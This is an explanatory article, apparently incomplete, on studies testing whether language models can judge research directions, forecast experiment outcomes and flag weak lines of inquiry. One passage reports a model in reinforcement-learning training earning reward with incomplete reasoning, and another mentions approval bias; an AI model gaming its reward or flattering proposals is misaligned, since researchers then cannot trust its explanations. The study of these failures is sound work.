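# Can AI assistants judge research direction and flag weak approaches during scientific work?

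## What it means to judge a line of inquiry

A line of inquiry is a question that a researcher pursues by a particular approach through a series of experiments or steps. To judge one is to estimate, before the results exist, whether it is worth pursuing. Researchers make such judgements when they decide which experiment to do next, whether an approach that has yielded little deserves another month, or what to try instead. They have usually done this alone or with colleagues and supervisors, but they can now also get comments on a research plan from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A group of experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, has tried to measure how good those comments are.

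Some of these experiments use a language model only to read proposals. Others use a research agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. The software that supplies the loop and the tools is called the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together.

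### A low score with three explanations

In late 2025 the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares AI agents, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the paper's results. Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks. This score had at least three possible explanations: the model might be poor at this kind of work, the scaffold might be limiting it, or the grading might be rejecting correct answers.

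The team describes what happened next in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model in a different scaffold and got 78%. He also found faults in the grading, which had, for example, rejected 96.12 when 96.124991… was expected. The team spent three days checking his findings, which was prudent because Anthropic makes the model. It then accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed one task that was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. This brought the score to 95%, which means the model had been capable of nearly all the work from the start.

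That is easy to see afterwards, but a careful person might well have left the scaffold alone beforehand, since the older Opus 4.1 scores almost 10 percentage points higher in the team's own scaffold than in the one Carlini used. The grading had also looked sound, because when the benchmark was new, the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks and rarely got far enough to expose the grading's faults.

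An assistant could have helped at the 42% stage in four ways. It could have forecast a result, such as a 30% chance that a new scaffold would lift the score above 60%. It could have ranked the three explanations in the order to test them. It could have flagged a weak line of inquiry by warning, before the outcome was known, that a plan such as retraining the model on reproduction tasks looked like a poor use of time. Or it could have proposed something better, such as reading the failed attempts by hand before changing anything.

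Skill at one of these acts does not guarantee skill at another. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a weak model is the explanation and a 20% chance that the scaffold is. If swapping the scaffold takes an afternoon and retraining the model takes months, the researcher should still test the scaffold first, because a ranking has to account for effort and value as well as likelihood. An accurate forecast can also be useless, since an experiment whose outcome everyone can predict is seldom worth running. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, separates forecasting from ranking by having agents give each proposed experiment a probability of success and then rank the experiments by how much they deserve pursuit. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) also separates predicting outcomes from choosing a project's next direction. A correct flag still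 leaves the researcher without a plan unless someone can also propose a replacement.

### Tactics, questions and taste

The CORE-Bench example has so far involved only tactical choices, which are decisions about what to try next and what to drop within a given research problem. Rewriting the scaffold after someone has decided to do so is execution. Deciding whether reproducing published papers is worth measuring at all is a choice of question, and rerunning the benchmark could not settle it.

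Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same division as a career path. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, the employee gets a goal, perhaps to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. An agent might do very well on the repair and badly on the rest, and a test that reports only whether the final product works cannot show which of these abilities produced the score. *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020), which draws on interviews, describes the whole process as a set of interlinked decisions, so a test that isolates one of them is easier to interpret but somewhat less realistic.

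Skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are in is usually called research taste. Kanke traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked at Bell Laboratories for thirty years and lectured in March 1986 on why so few scientists do work that lasts. Hamming (1986), in *You and Your Research*, described much of what later authors mean by taste, though he did not call it that. His best-known advice is to work on important problems, and he counted a problem as important only if someone had "a reasonable attack" on it. He therefore excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, even though they would have enormous consequences. The great scientists he had observed kept some ten to twenty important problems in mind and dropped everything else when they saw a way to attack one.

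Several of his remarks apply to weak lines of inquiry. He thought some colleagues who worked at least as hard as he did achieved less because they worked on the wrong things. He said good scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead but doubt it enough to notice where it fails. He also described older researchers who continue in a direction that was right when they started, even after the field has moved. He avoided colleagues he called "sound absorbers", who say yes to every idea. A language model would be no more useful to him if it had an approval bias, meaning a tendency to call proposals sound or promising whatever their quality.

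Hamming drew on what he saw and read over four decades, much of it at one unusually successful laboratory, so his account is better as a description of the skill than as proof of what produces discoveries. Recent definitions of taste also differ in scope, so two studies that report on it may have measured different things. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes judging what to read. Anthropic adds knowing which results to trust. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results as taste, but it fixes the problem in advance and measures only the other two. It does so with a compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the researcher needs to reach the same score.

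### What a judgement is scored against

An experimenter can only mark a judgement right or wrong by comparing it with a ground truth. Studies in this field use four kinds of ground truth.

The most direct way to judge a line of inquiry is to run the experiment and measure the outcome. This works well where experiments are quick and have a clear score, which tends to exclude the long, messy projects where good judgement would help most. Any fault in the scoring also carries over to the judgement. After the repairs to CORE-Bench, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the agents' logs and, in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, reported 15 tasks with errors and 20 in which an agent could reach the answer by a shortcut. Even with perfect measurement, somebody has to decide what counts as success. The same improvement of 6 percentage points would pass a threshold of 5 but fail one of 8.

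Expert preference is available even when nobody can run the experiment, and it is often the only way to judge the choice of research question. But experts disagree, and they can be wrong even when they agree. Matching their preferences perfectly shows that an assistant shares their opinions, including the mistaken ones.

A judge using hindsight knows how a project ended and looks back at the options open at some earlier point. Anthropic used hindsight in a test that replayed research sessions from just before they went off course. The record covers only the path the researchers took, so the judge has to imagine the outcome of any suggestion nobody tried. When a listener suggested to Hamming that luck had brought him to Los Alamos and Bell Laboratories, he replied that he did not know "the alternate branches", and a hindsight judge doesn't know them either. Knowing the outcome can also make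 a sensible gamble that happened to fail look like a blunder.

The remaining kind of evidence is the later literature. An experimenter shows a model what was known at some date, then checks whether the field went on to pursue the directions the model favoured, or how fast the papers it chose gathered citations. Such data are plentiful, but they measure popularity, which depends on fashion and funding as well as merit, and directions that failed may leave no paper behind. The model may also have been trained on the later papers, in which case it is recalling the answer. Kanke's experiments start from papers only weeks old so that an agent has little follow-up work to find and repeat.

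### Reading the numbers

Many studies use pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two options and picks the better one. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), for example, the options are two research ideas with the same goal, and the right answer is whichever scored better on a set of benchmarks. Random guessing scores 50%, and a judge that reliably beats that can be useful to a laboratory with more ideas than it can test. Many models change their answer when the order of the options changes, so *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks each question in both orders and gives credit only if both answers are right. Random guessing then scores 25%, so a score of 45% is well above chance, although it would be below chance under the ordinary rule.

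In a pairwise test, the judge picks the better of two ideas and never has to say that either is weak. Even if both are hopeless, the judge scores a point for picking the better one. High pairwise accuracy is therefore evidence that a judge can rank ideas, but only weak evidence that it can flag bad ones.

Every such percentage comes from a limited number of cases, and a confidence interval shows the resulting uncertainty. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. One agent that Nadgir and colleagues tested solved 32 of 39 tasks, or 82.1%, with an interval of 67.3% to 91.0%. For a judge who is right on 58 of 100 pairs, the interval is roughly 48% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If the judge is right on 580 of 1,000 pairs, the interval narrows to about 55% to 61% and excludes 50%.

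How often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of lines that are weak. For example, a checker might catch 70% of weak lines and wrongly flag 30% of good ones. If 70 out of 100 lines are weak, it flags 49 weak lines and 9 good ones, so 49 of its 58 flags are right. If only 10 are weak, it flags 7 weak lines and 27 good ones, so 7 of its 34 flags are right.

| Weak lines in 100 | Flags | Flags that are right | Unflagged lines that are good |
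|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 58 | 49 (84%) | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| 50 | 50 | 35 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| 10 | 34 | 7 (21%) | 63 of 66 (95%) |

The checker has the same skill and the same overall accuracy, 70%, in every row. A researcher who trusted its flags would do well where most lines are weak, but would discard about four good ideas for every bad one where few are weak. In the top row, where weak lines are common, an unflagged line is as likely to be weak as good. An accuracy of 70% does not by itself prove skill, since flagging everything would be 70% accurate in the top row and flagging nothing would be 90% accurate in the bottom one. Anthropic advises testing agents on cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Such a test exposes a checker that always gives the same answer, but the share of correct flags on a balanced test will not carry over to a laboratory with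 a different mix of ideas.

The corresponding property for forecasts is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many results an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. But a forecaster who knows that 30% of experiments succeed can be perfectly calibrated just by answering "30%" every time, which doesn't help anyone choose between experiments.

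### Dropping a good idea or continuing a bad one

A researcher who acts on such advice may drop a good idea or continue a bad one, and these mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Let C be the loss from continuing a line that turns out to be weak, and V the net value lost by abandoning one that would have worked. Dropping the line makes sense when the probability that it is weak exceeds V / (V + C).

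C is small for a short computer run, such as the experiments in Kanke's study, which last at most 45 minutes on a single graphics processor. If a good result is worth twenty times the cost of a failed run, the researcher should drop the idea only when at least 95% sure that it is weak, so even the 84% flag in the table is not enough to justify dropping it.

The threshold for stopping is much lower in laboratory work. The biologist Alon (2009) warns that a typical project takes years even if it seems doable in months, and that each week spent choosing a problem can save months or years later. He does not let new members of his group commit to a problem in their first three months. Michael Fischbach of Stanford, who teaches a course on choosing research problems, gives similar advice in Yanai and Lercher's podcast episode *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree*. If success in a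 two-year study would gain only twice as much as failure would lose, the threshold falls to 67%. The 84% flag is then reason enough to stop. The 21% flag from the same checker still is not, though it might justify a week of quick checks first.

Dropping a good idea is also harder to detect than continuing a bad one, because it mostly leaves no trace, while a bad idea usually becomes apparent eventually through failed experiments and spent money. Hamming repeated a story, which he said he could not vouch for, about Berkeley physicists who had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission but left them unanalysed because they were busy building more equipment. If the story is true, people know of the mistake only because a group in Europe made the discovery. Counting wrongly dropped ideas requires running the rejected experiments too, so Kanke's study attempts every experiment the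 agents propose, including those they rank last.

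## Replaying research sessions that went off course

Of the experiments in this field, one by Anthropic comes closest to testing whether an assistant would notice a poor research decision. Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code, a program in which Claude models read files and write and run code. They often bring it open-ended problems, such as why a training run keeps crashing or, as in the CORE-Bench case, why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In June 2026, Anthropic published the results of replaying some of these sessions, recorded between January and March, from just before the researcher made a poor choice.

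### How the replay worked

The experimenters collected 129 detours, in which a researcher pursued a direction that led the session away from its goal before it got back on track. For each one, they gave a Claude model only the work that came before the detour and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the first model had suggested the better next step.

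Anthropic ran nine models through this procedure. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, the 95% intervals are roughly 43% to 60% for Opus 4.5 and 55% to 72% for Mythos Preview. The improvement of 13 percentage points is probably real but could be as small as one or two points. These intervals treat the moments as unrelated and would be wider if many moments came from the same few people or projects.

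The chart of results also has a line marked "practical ceiling". To get it, Anthropic had a model read the whole session, including the ending, and write an ideal next step, which then went through the same comparison. Even an adviser who knows the answer may be unable to score 100%, because at some moments the researcher's step was nearly as good as any other. The gap between 64% and the ceiling is therefore a better measure of the remaining room for improvement than the gap between 64% and 100%. However, the model writing the ideal step and the model judging it both see the ending, so they may agree for that reason alone.

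As a control, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, with an interval of roughly 14% to 28%.

### What the 64% can support

Anthropic warns that the 64% is not a like-for-like comparison of model and human, because it deliberately picked moments where the human's choice had room for improvement. Suppose two equally good researchers each take a sound step at 70% of moments, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second will have done better at 70% of the moments where the first went wrong, and at none of the moments where the first did well. Real mistakes overlap, since a confusing situation confuses most people, so in practice the second would do better at fewer than 70% of the first's mistakes. Still, a model no better than the researchers, or even somewhat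 worse, could often beat their choices on the detours and seldom on the control set.

Anthropic did not show the same cut-off records to colleagues who did not know the sessions, so it could not check whether Mythos Preview does better than a person seeing them for the first time. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model faced the same moments, selected in the same way. Anthropic uses the human's choice mainly as a reference point for measuring progress over time, and the results support that use better than they support a claim that the model has better judgment than researchers.

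Hindsight also probably raises the 64% at detours, where the judge has seen the researcher's step fail, and lowers the 20% in the control set, where the judge has seen it succeed. The effect at detours isn't decisive, or Opus 4.5 would have scored far more than 51%. Still, the true gap in quality between the model's advice at bad moments and at good ones may be smaller than it looks.

Anthropic ran the control to check for bias in the judge, which belongs to the same family as the models it was judging and might favour their writing or reasoning. The low score on strong moments rules out a judge that always prefers what Claude proposes. The control could still miss a mild preference, because adding a few points to both scores would be hard to notice. Human judges, or a judge from another developer, would have tested for bias more directly.

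The selection also left out some of the most important cases. Every session in the sample got back on track, so the 129 moments include no line of inquiry that a researcher should have abandoned but never did. The detours also happened within working sessions rather than over months. The researchers were already using Claude when they took the wrong turn, so the "human choice" was made by a person working with an assistant.

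The experimenters also found the bad turn themselves and cut the record just before it, so the model never had to notice a problem without being asked. In ordinary work, no one marks that point, and an assistant has to decide for itself when raising a concern is worth the interruption.

### Mixing detours with ordinary moments

The two scores allow a rough estimate of what would happen if an assistant spoke up at every step. The calculation below is illustrative and does not come from Anthropic. It treats every moment as either a detour, where the judge prefers the model's step 64% of the time, or a strong move, where the judge prefers it 20% of the time. If a share *d* of moments are detours, the judge prefers the model's step at this share of all moments:

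0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

| Detours per 100 moments | Model preferred at detours | Model preferred at strong moves | Model preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 25 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| 50 | 32 | 10 | 42 |
| 68 | 44 | 6 | 50 |

If a tenth of moments are detours, the judge prefers the model's step about 24% of the time. The model passes 50% only when about two thirds of moments are detours, which would mean the research was going very badly. Both estimates have wide ranges. Using the low ends of both intervals and then the high ends puts the 24% between 18% and 32%, and the two thirds between half and nearly nine tenths. Anthropic also reports the 20% for its models in general, so Mythos Preview may do better or worse on strong moments. Neither sample covers the many real moments that are neither detours nor strong moves.

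The advice can still be useful despite the low overall figure, because a researcher can easily ignore a suggestion. But the researcher would have to pick out the better suggestions, which in the top row are only 24 of 100. Of those 24, 18 arrive when the researcher was already doing well and 6 arrive at a detour. A researcher who followed every suggestion would replace 90 strong moves, 72 of them with something the judge did not consider better. An assistant that could recognise detours and speak only then would be right 64% of the time. Recognising detours would therefore make the advice much more useful, but the replay did not measure whether an assistant can do it.

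It is hard to know how common detours are, but a dataset of research histories gives a rough estimate. For *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used histories from Git, software that programmers use to record successive versions of their code. They searched some 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and found 599 whose code had a detailed enough history before publication. A language model then grouped the recorded changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as adopting a new training method or adding an experiment. By the end of the record, 76.3% of these decisions were still in effect, later choices had replaced 12.1%, and the papers' authors had dropped 11.5% without a clear successor.

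The formula gives about 25% if only dropped decisions count as detours, and about 30% if replaced ones count too. Neither category really matches Anthropic's detours. A replaced decision may have been a sensible start, and a failed attempt that nobody saved to the repository isn't recorded. The labelling rule also counts a decision as retained unless there is evidence to the contrary. Every project in the dataset ended in a paper, and unsuccessful projects presumably contain more detours.

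### Scoring a suggestion against what the authors did

Gong and colleagues also used these histories to test how well a model predicts the next decision. Their method avoids one problem with Anthropic's test because they did not select moments where humans had made mistakes. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, the first one, two or three decisions from each of 134 projects and had it propose the next. A judge model compared each proposal with what the project's researchers did. It gave up to two points for acting on the same part of the project and up to two for taking the same kind of action. It ignored details, so a proposal to add one dataset to an evaluation fully matched a decision to add a different one.

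The model averaged about 1.3 out of 4 without help and about 1.6 with written guidance that another model had distilled from the decision histories of 19 other projects. With guidance distilled from finished papers alone, it averaged about 1.3, the same as with no guidance. This supports the main argument of Gong and colleagues that published papers leave out much of what one would need to learn how projects develop. To check the scale, the researchers had a model write deliberate near misses, which were decisions in the same broad area that acted on a different part of the project. These averaged 2.4, so even with the better guidance, the model's predictions were on average further from the authors' choice than the deliberate near misses were.

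This score measures only how closely the model's proposal matches the authors' next step, so a low score doesn't prove bad judgement. A model loses points for proposing something better than what the authors did, and it can get full marks for proposing a step they took and later abandoned. Anthropic's judge, by contrast, could reward a model for departing from what the researcher did.

How much weight to give the original researchers' path is debatable. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recommends using their next step as a reference where one exists, but giving credit for either that step or a later one so that a model isn't penalized for skipping ahead. It also warns that researchers may misremember the order of their steps, and suggests checking their accounts against code and logs. Git histories don't depend on memory, but they seldom record the reasons for a decision.

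Some evidence also suggests that informed outsiders often prefer a different direction from the one a project's authors recommend. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, ten people read summaries of machine-learning projects and chose between the authors' recommended next direction and a plausible one borrowed from a similar paper. They picked the authors' direction in 61% of 95 choices. This was a small pilot, but if people with some knowledge of the field disagree with the authors that often, a model's disagreement with them is only weak evidence against the model. Eight models were shown the full set of 80 pairs in both orders, and they chose the authors' direction both times for between 45.0% and 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

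*ARE-bench* (2026) uses a checklist to score an agent's work, rather than treating the researcher's original path as the right answer. Each task starts in the middle of a real researcher's session, with the unfinished files and failed attempts still in place. An evaluator then applies the checklist, which allows for good steps that the researcher never took. However, the result depends on who wrote the checklist, and the benchmark's developers acknowledge that an evaluator can miss evidence or give too much credit to a plausible claim.

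### When the mistaken plan came from an AI agent

Anthropic's sample consists of human mistakes, whereas *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects 248 moments at which a senior researcher corrected an AI agent's plan. The moments come from 26 projects in fields such as applied mathematics, robotics and biological imaging, which agents ran for weeks or months under human supervision. A model sees the original and corrected plans, usually with the project's files as they stood before the correction, and must choose the better one. This should be easier than Anthropic's task, since someone else has already written the better plan.

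One case closely resembles the CORE-Bench episode. An agent was looking for test problems of suitable difficulty for a small language model, but the model scored zero on all 480 attempts at three groups of coding problems. According to a note in the project files, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, so the agent planned to repeat the tasks with a larger model. The senior researcher insisted on keeping the small one. An audit later found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, a fault that would also have affected the larger model. After regrading, 70 of the 480 attempts were marked correct.

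Models did badly on these cases. The table shows how often each model, set to a medium amount of reasoning, chose the corrected plan, averaged over both orders of presentation.

| Judge | With the project files | With the two plans only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 33.1% | 54.0% |
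| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4% | not tested |

Guessing would score 50%, and four of the five models scored clearly below that when given the project files. Astra's best score at any reasoning setting was 63.5%. The thirteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who provided the human score outscored every model, though they had no earlier contact with the projects. Anthropic's test lacked a comparison with outsiders like these.

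The selection of cases puts the models at a disadvantage here, whereas it favored them in Anthropic's replay. In every case an AI agent had gone wrong, so models that share its habits will tend to repeat the mistake. Sun and colleagues also kept mainly cases on which models gave varying answers, and they judged this using the same five models whose scores they report. They therefore describe the scores as diagnostic, not as an estimate of accuracy on research decisions in general. Models beat humans in Anthropic's replay at moments when humans had erred, and they approve of AI plans here at moments when an AI had erred, so the two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Neither result shows whether models or humans would judge better at a moment picked at random.

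The corrected plans also contain some hindsight, because a language model reconstructed each one from the researcher's intervention and the investigation that followed. In the coding case, the researcher had only asked to keep the small model and find suitable tasks, but the corrected plan also includes the repair to the scorer that the later audit prompted. A careful judge could have found the fault, which was visible in the code at the time, but the "human" option was still sometimes better than what the researcher had said.

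All five models did worse with the project files than without them. Their average score fell from 55.8% to 39.2%, although Astra's drop was small enough to be chance. The files contain results and the original agent's explanations, including the wrong ones. In the coding case, Opus 5 accepted the note's claim that scoring faults had been ruled out and cited the files in support of the mistaken plan. Long documents can lower accuracy for other reasons, so the agent's explanations may not account for the whole drop.

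In Anthropic's replay, the model read only what came before the detour, not the researcher's reasoning during it. An assistant consulted an hour into a detour would read that reasoning too, and the results from *SciΠvot* suggest that it might be persuaded. Its advice could therefore be worse when the researcher most needs it.

Asking the models to reconsider helped only a little. Sun and colleagues had each model review its answer twice without telling it whether it had been right. Across all models, the first review corrected 422 wrong choices and abandoned 302 right ones, and the second corrected 264 and abandoned 305. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second. Repeated questioning may therefore change a model's answer without improving it. In one run of the coding case, Opus 5 began with the larger model, switched to repairing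 the scorer, and then returned to the larger model because of a claim that the code contradicted.

### Whether advice changes what researchers decide

All of these experiments grade the model's suggestion or choice. An assistant is useful only if the researcher makes better decisions with it than without it, and none of them measured that. Anthropic's researchers had finished their sessions before any model proposed an alternative, and the papers in Gong and colleagues' dataset were already published.

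The human participants in *SciΠvot* had an AI assistant that could explain the project files and the differences between the two plans. By default it ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, which chose the corrected plan only 29.2% of the time when it judged the cases itself. The participants chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time, so they evidently did not just defer to the model's preference. But no group worked without the assistant, so it is unclear whether it helped participants, perhaps by finding the relevant files quickly, or talked some of them out of a correct answer.

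A direct test would give researchers suggestions at randomly chosen decision points and compare how the work progressed with and without them. It would need to count the good steps that researchers abandoned because of the assistant's advice as well as the detours they avoided, because the mixing calculation suggests that there are many more chances to abandon a good step than to avoid a detour. Asking researchers whether the advice had helped would be a poor substitute. When Anthropic reported its staff's estimates of how much more they produce with AI, it cited research by the evaluation organisation METR showing that developers can overestimate such gains.

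## Predicting which of two ideas will work

Judging an assistant's suggestion that a researcher never tried requires guessing how it would have turned out. When researchers have already tested both options, an experimenter can instead ask a model which did better, without showing it the results, and check its answer against the measured outcome. Machine-learning papers contain thousands of such comparisons, because most of them report how a new method scored against older ones.

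### Learning from published comparisons

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues built what they describe as the first benchmark for this task. They collected ideas and results from conference papers and paired ideas that had the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety training). If two ideas had been compared on several benchmarks, the winner was the one that did better on most of them. Human annotators checked the test pairs and corrected or removed the faulty ones, which typically contained invented results or treated a low score as bad on a measure where lower is better.

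The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, which means it trained the model further on examples of this one task. It kept another 1,585 pairs for testing, all from papers published after GPT-4.1's training data ends, so the model could not have memorized which idea won. In the finished system, an agent searches for related papers and passes what it finds to the fine-tuned model, which makes the prediction.

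The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Models without the special training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing even when they had the same retrieved papers, so looking up related work was not enough. The team also recruited 25 experts to judge pairs from natural-language processing (NLP), which deals with text. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the system was right 64.4% of the time. The 77% covers all fields, so the fair comparison with the experts is the 64.4%. The system was evidently less accurate on NLP than on the rest.

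A search agent might also find later papers that reveal the answer, so the team's small test on unpublished ideas is an important check. The ideas came from an earlier study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each proposal. Wen and colleagues paired each proposal with the baseline it was meant to beat and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system got 21 of them right, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%. That interval includes 50%, so the result is encouraging but could be luck. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the proposals beat their baselines, since a judge that always picked the baseline would be right every time a proposal failed. The proposals were all prompting methods for language models, so the result should be compared with the system's NLP score of 64.4%, not with 77%. There is no sign of a drop on unpublished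 ideas, though a test with only 33 pairs could easily miss one.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests whether a much smaller model can learn the same skill. The researchers used Papers with Code, a website that collected leaderboards of published results. For each leaderboard, a language model described the research goal and each competing idea. The researchers then paired ideas whose scores were about one, two or three standard deviations apart, which gave 11,488 pairs, 869 of them for testing. The winner of each pair is the idea that scored better on a single benchmark, not on a majority of several.

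Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% when trained only to name the winner, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 20.13% according to the paper's introduction and 30% according to its abstract. Both figures are far below chance, so the scoring probably also counted answers as wrong if they were unusable or changed with the order of the ideas.

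The team also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out an argument and gets a reward when its final answer is right. At first the model got the reward with incomplete reasoning, so the researchers added an earlier round of training on worked arguments. GPT-5 wrote most of these, and the researchers kept its arguments only when they reached the right answer. The resulting model explains its choices and gets 71.35% right, about six percentage points less than the model that only names a winner. A researcher may accept the lower accuracy because a written argument can expose a bad assumption. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can get it even when its explanation is wrong.

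Both studies are offline tests. The experiments were over before the models made any predictions, and nobody used the predictions to decide what to run.

### What published pairs leave out and give away

Most ideas that fail never reach a paper or a leaderboard. Someone thought both ideas in a published pair were worth implementing, and at least one usually worked well enough to publish. High accuracy on such pairs is therefore evidence that a model can rank ideas that have already been selected in this way. A laboratory's own list contains many ideas that would not have been selected, and it may be easier or harder to rank. Kanke's study avoids this selection by having agents forecast the results of experiments they have just proposed.

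The descriptions can also leak the result, because whoever writes them has usually read the whole paper. Mule and colleagues told their model to leave out results, dates, and the names of authors and methods. They checked the test descriptions by hand, found about 4% incomplete and about 8% incorrect, and removed any remaining statements about performance. Subtler clues are harder to remove. A description may be longer or more enthusiastic because it came from the paper that proposed the idea, and newer ideas tend to beat older ones because people publish improvements.

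Wen and colleagues tested for several such clues. Their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and it showed only a slight preference for longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it much. The team also used a language model to suggest other features the system might rely on, such as more complex mathematics, and kept 289 of them to test. On average, accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it pointed to the loser. A system that relied on one of these features alone would almost always fail on the second group, so 68.5% is good evidence that the system uses more than a shortcut. The difference of almost 13 points still suggests that shortcuts contribute, although some of them may be sensible. For example, more specialised ideas may often be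 better.

Mule and colleagues took the training and test ideas for each leaderboard from the same span of years. No idea appears in both sets, but the model learns from winners on the same leaderboard and in the same period as the ideas it is tested on, whereas a laboratory has to predict results that are later than everything in its records. The researchers therefore added two harder tests. One has 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards outside NLP, using papers from 2024 onwards, and the other has 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. They report that the model's skill carries over to both, which is better evidence of foresight than the 77.1%.

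BrainBench (2024), an earlier neuroscience benchmark, shows how much accuracy depends on the form of the question. Luo and colleagues had language models rewrite the findings in published abstracts while keeping the background and method. Judges then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. *LLMs surpass humans in predicting which neuroscience experiments will succeed* reports that language models were right 81% of the time and human experts 64%. The task is narrower than that title suggests, because both abstracts describe the same experiment rather than two competing ones, and a judge can look for the findings that best fit the rest of the abstract. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than their own task and point out that even a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters scores above 80%.

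*SciPredict*, a later test from Scale Labs, has 405 questions about the outcomes of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, drawn from studies published after March 2025. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. These scores aren't comparable with the 81% on BrainBench, where guessing would give 50%. Although some models did better than the experts, the low scores make it doubtful that models can already predict laboratory results in general.

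### Predicting from the code

Having experimenters produce and test the ideas themselves reduces the problems with using published papers. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) used 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning competitions. Each program had a measured score, and none of the programs had appeared in any model's training data. The researchers formed 18,438 pairs and asked models to pick the better program in each, given the code and a report on the competition's data.

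DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always picking the more complex program scored 50.8%, so the models were not just favoring complexity. These figures are less precise than the number of pairs suggests, because each program appears in about 41 pairs on average.

In a separate comparison of inputs, the report on the data helped. DeepSeek scored 56.7% with the code alone, 61.3% with the report added, and 56.8% when the report described the wrong data. The model was weaker on longer lists. Given five programs, it put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The correlation between its ranking and the true ranking was about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

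Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, invented the data as well. Each of their 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it. The recipes differ in the network's design (its architecture), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training), or both. To find the best recipe, the team ran each one ten times with different random starting points, and they kept a question only if one recipe was clearly best.

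The leading models chose correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers, who each answered 50 of the questions, averaged 51%, and the best of them reached 66%. That top score is less reliable than it looks because it comes from 33 correct answers out of 50, and the highest of ten scores probably includes some luck. On questions where only the architecture differs, the best human beat the models, scoring 65% against 58% to 61% for the leading models and 38% for GPT-6 Astra. This result is also uncertain, because if a third of the human's questions were of this type, 65% means about 11 correct answers out of 17.

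Some pairs of questions compared the same two recipes on different datasets. When the same recipe won on both datasets, AI models were right 81% to 95% of the time. When the winner changed, they were right only 46% to 50% of the time. A judge that always repeated its answer would get at most half of those questions right, and the models repeated their answer on 77% to 94% of all the pairs. They seem to have learned much more about which recipes usually work than about when those recipes fail. A conventional statistical model fitted to 87 features of the recipes and data reached 74.2% accuracy, which also suggests that general rules account for much of the AI models' success.

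Researchers seeking advice often want to know whether an approach that usually works will work in an unusual case. *ArchitectureIQ* tests only that judgement, not how people use it, so it did not save anyone from running experiments.

### Letting predictions decide what to run

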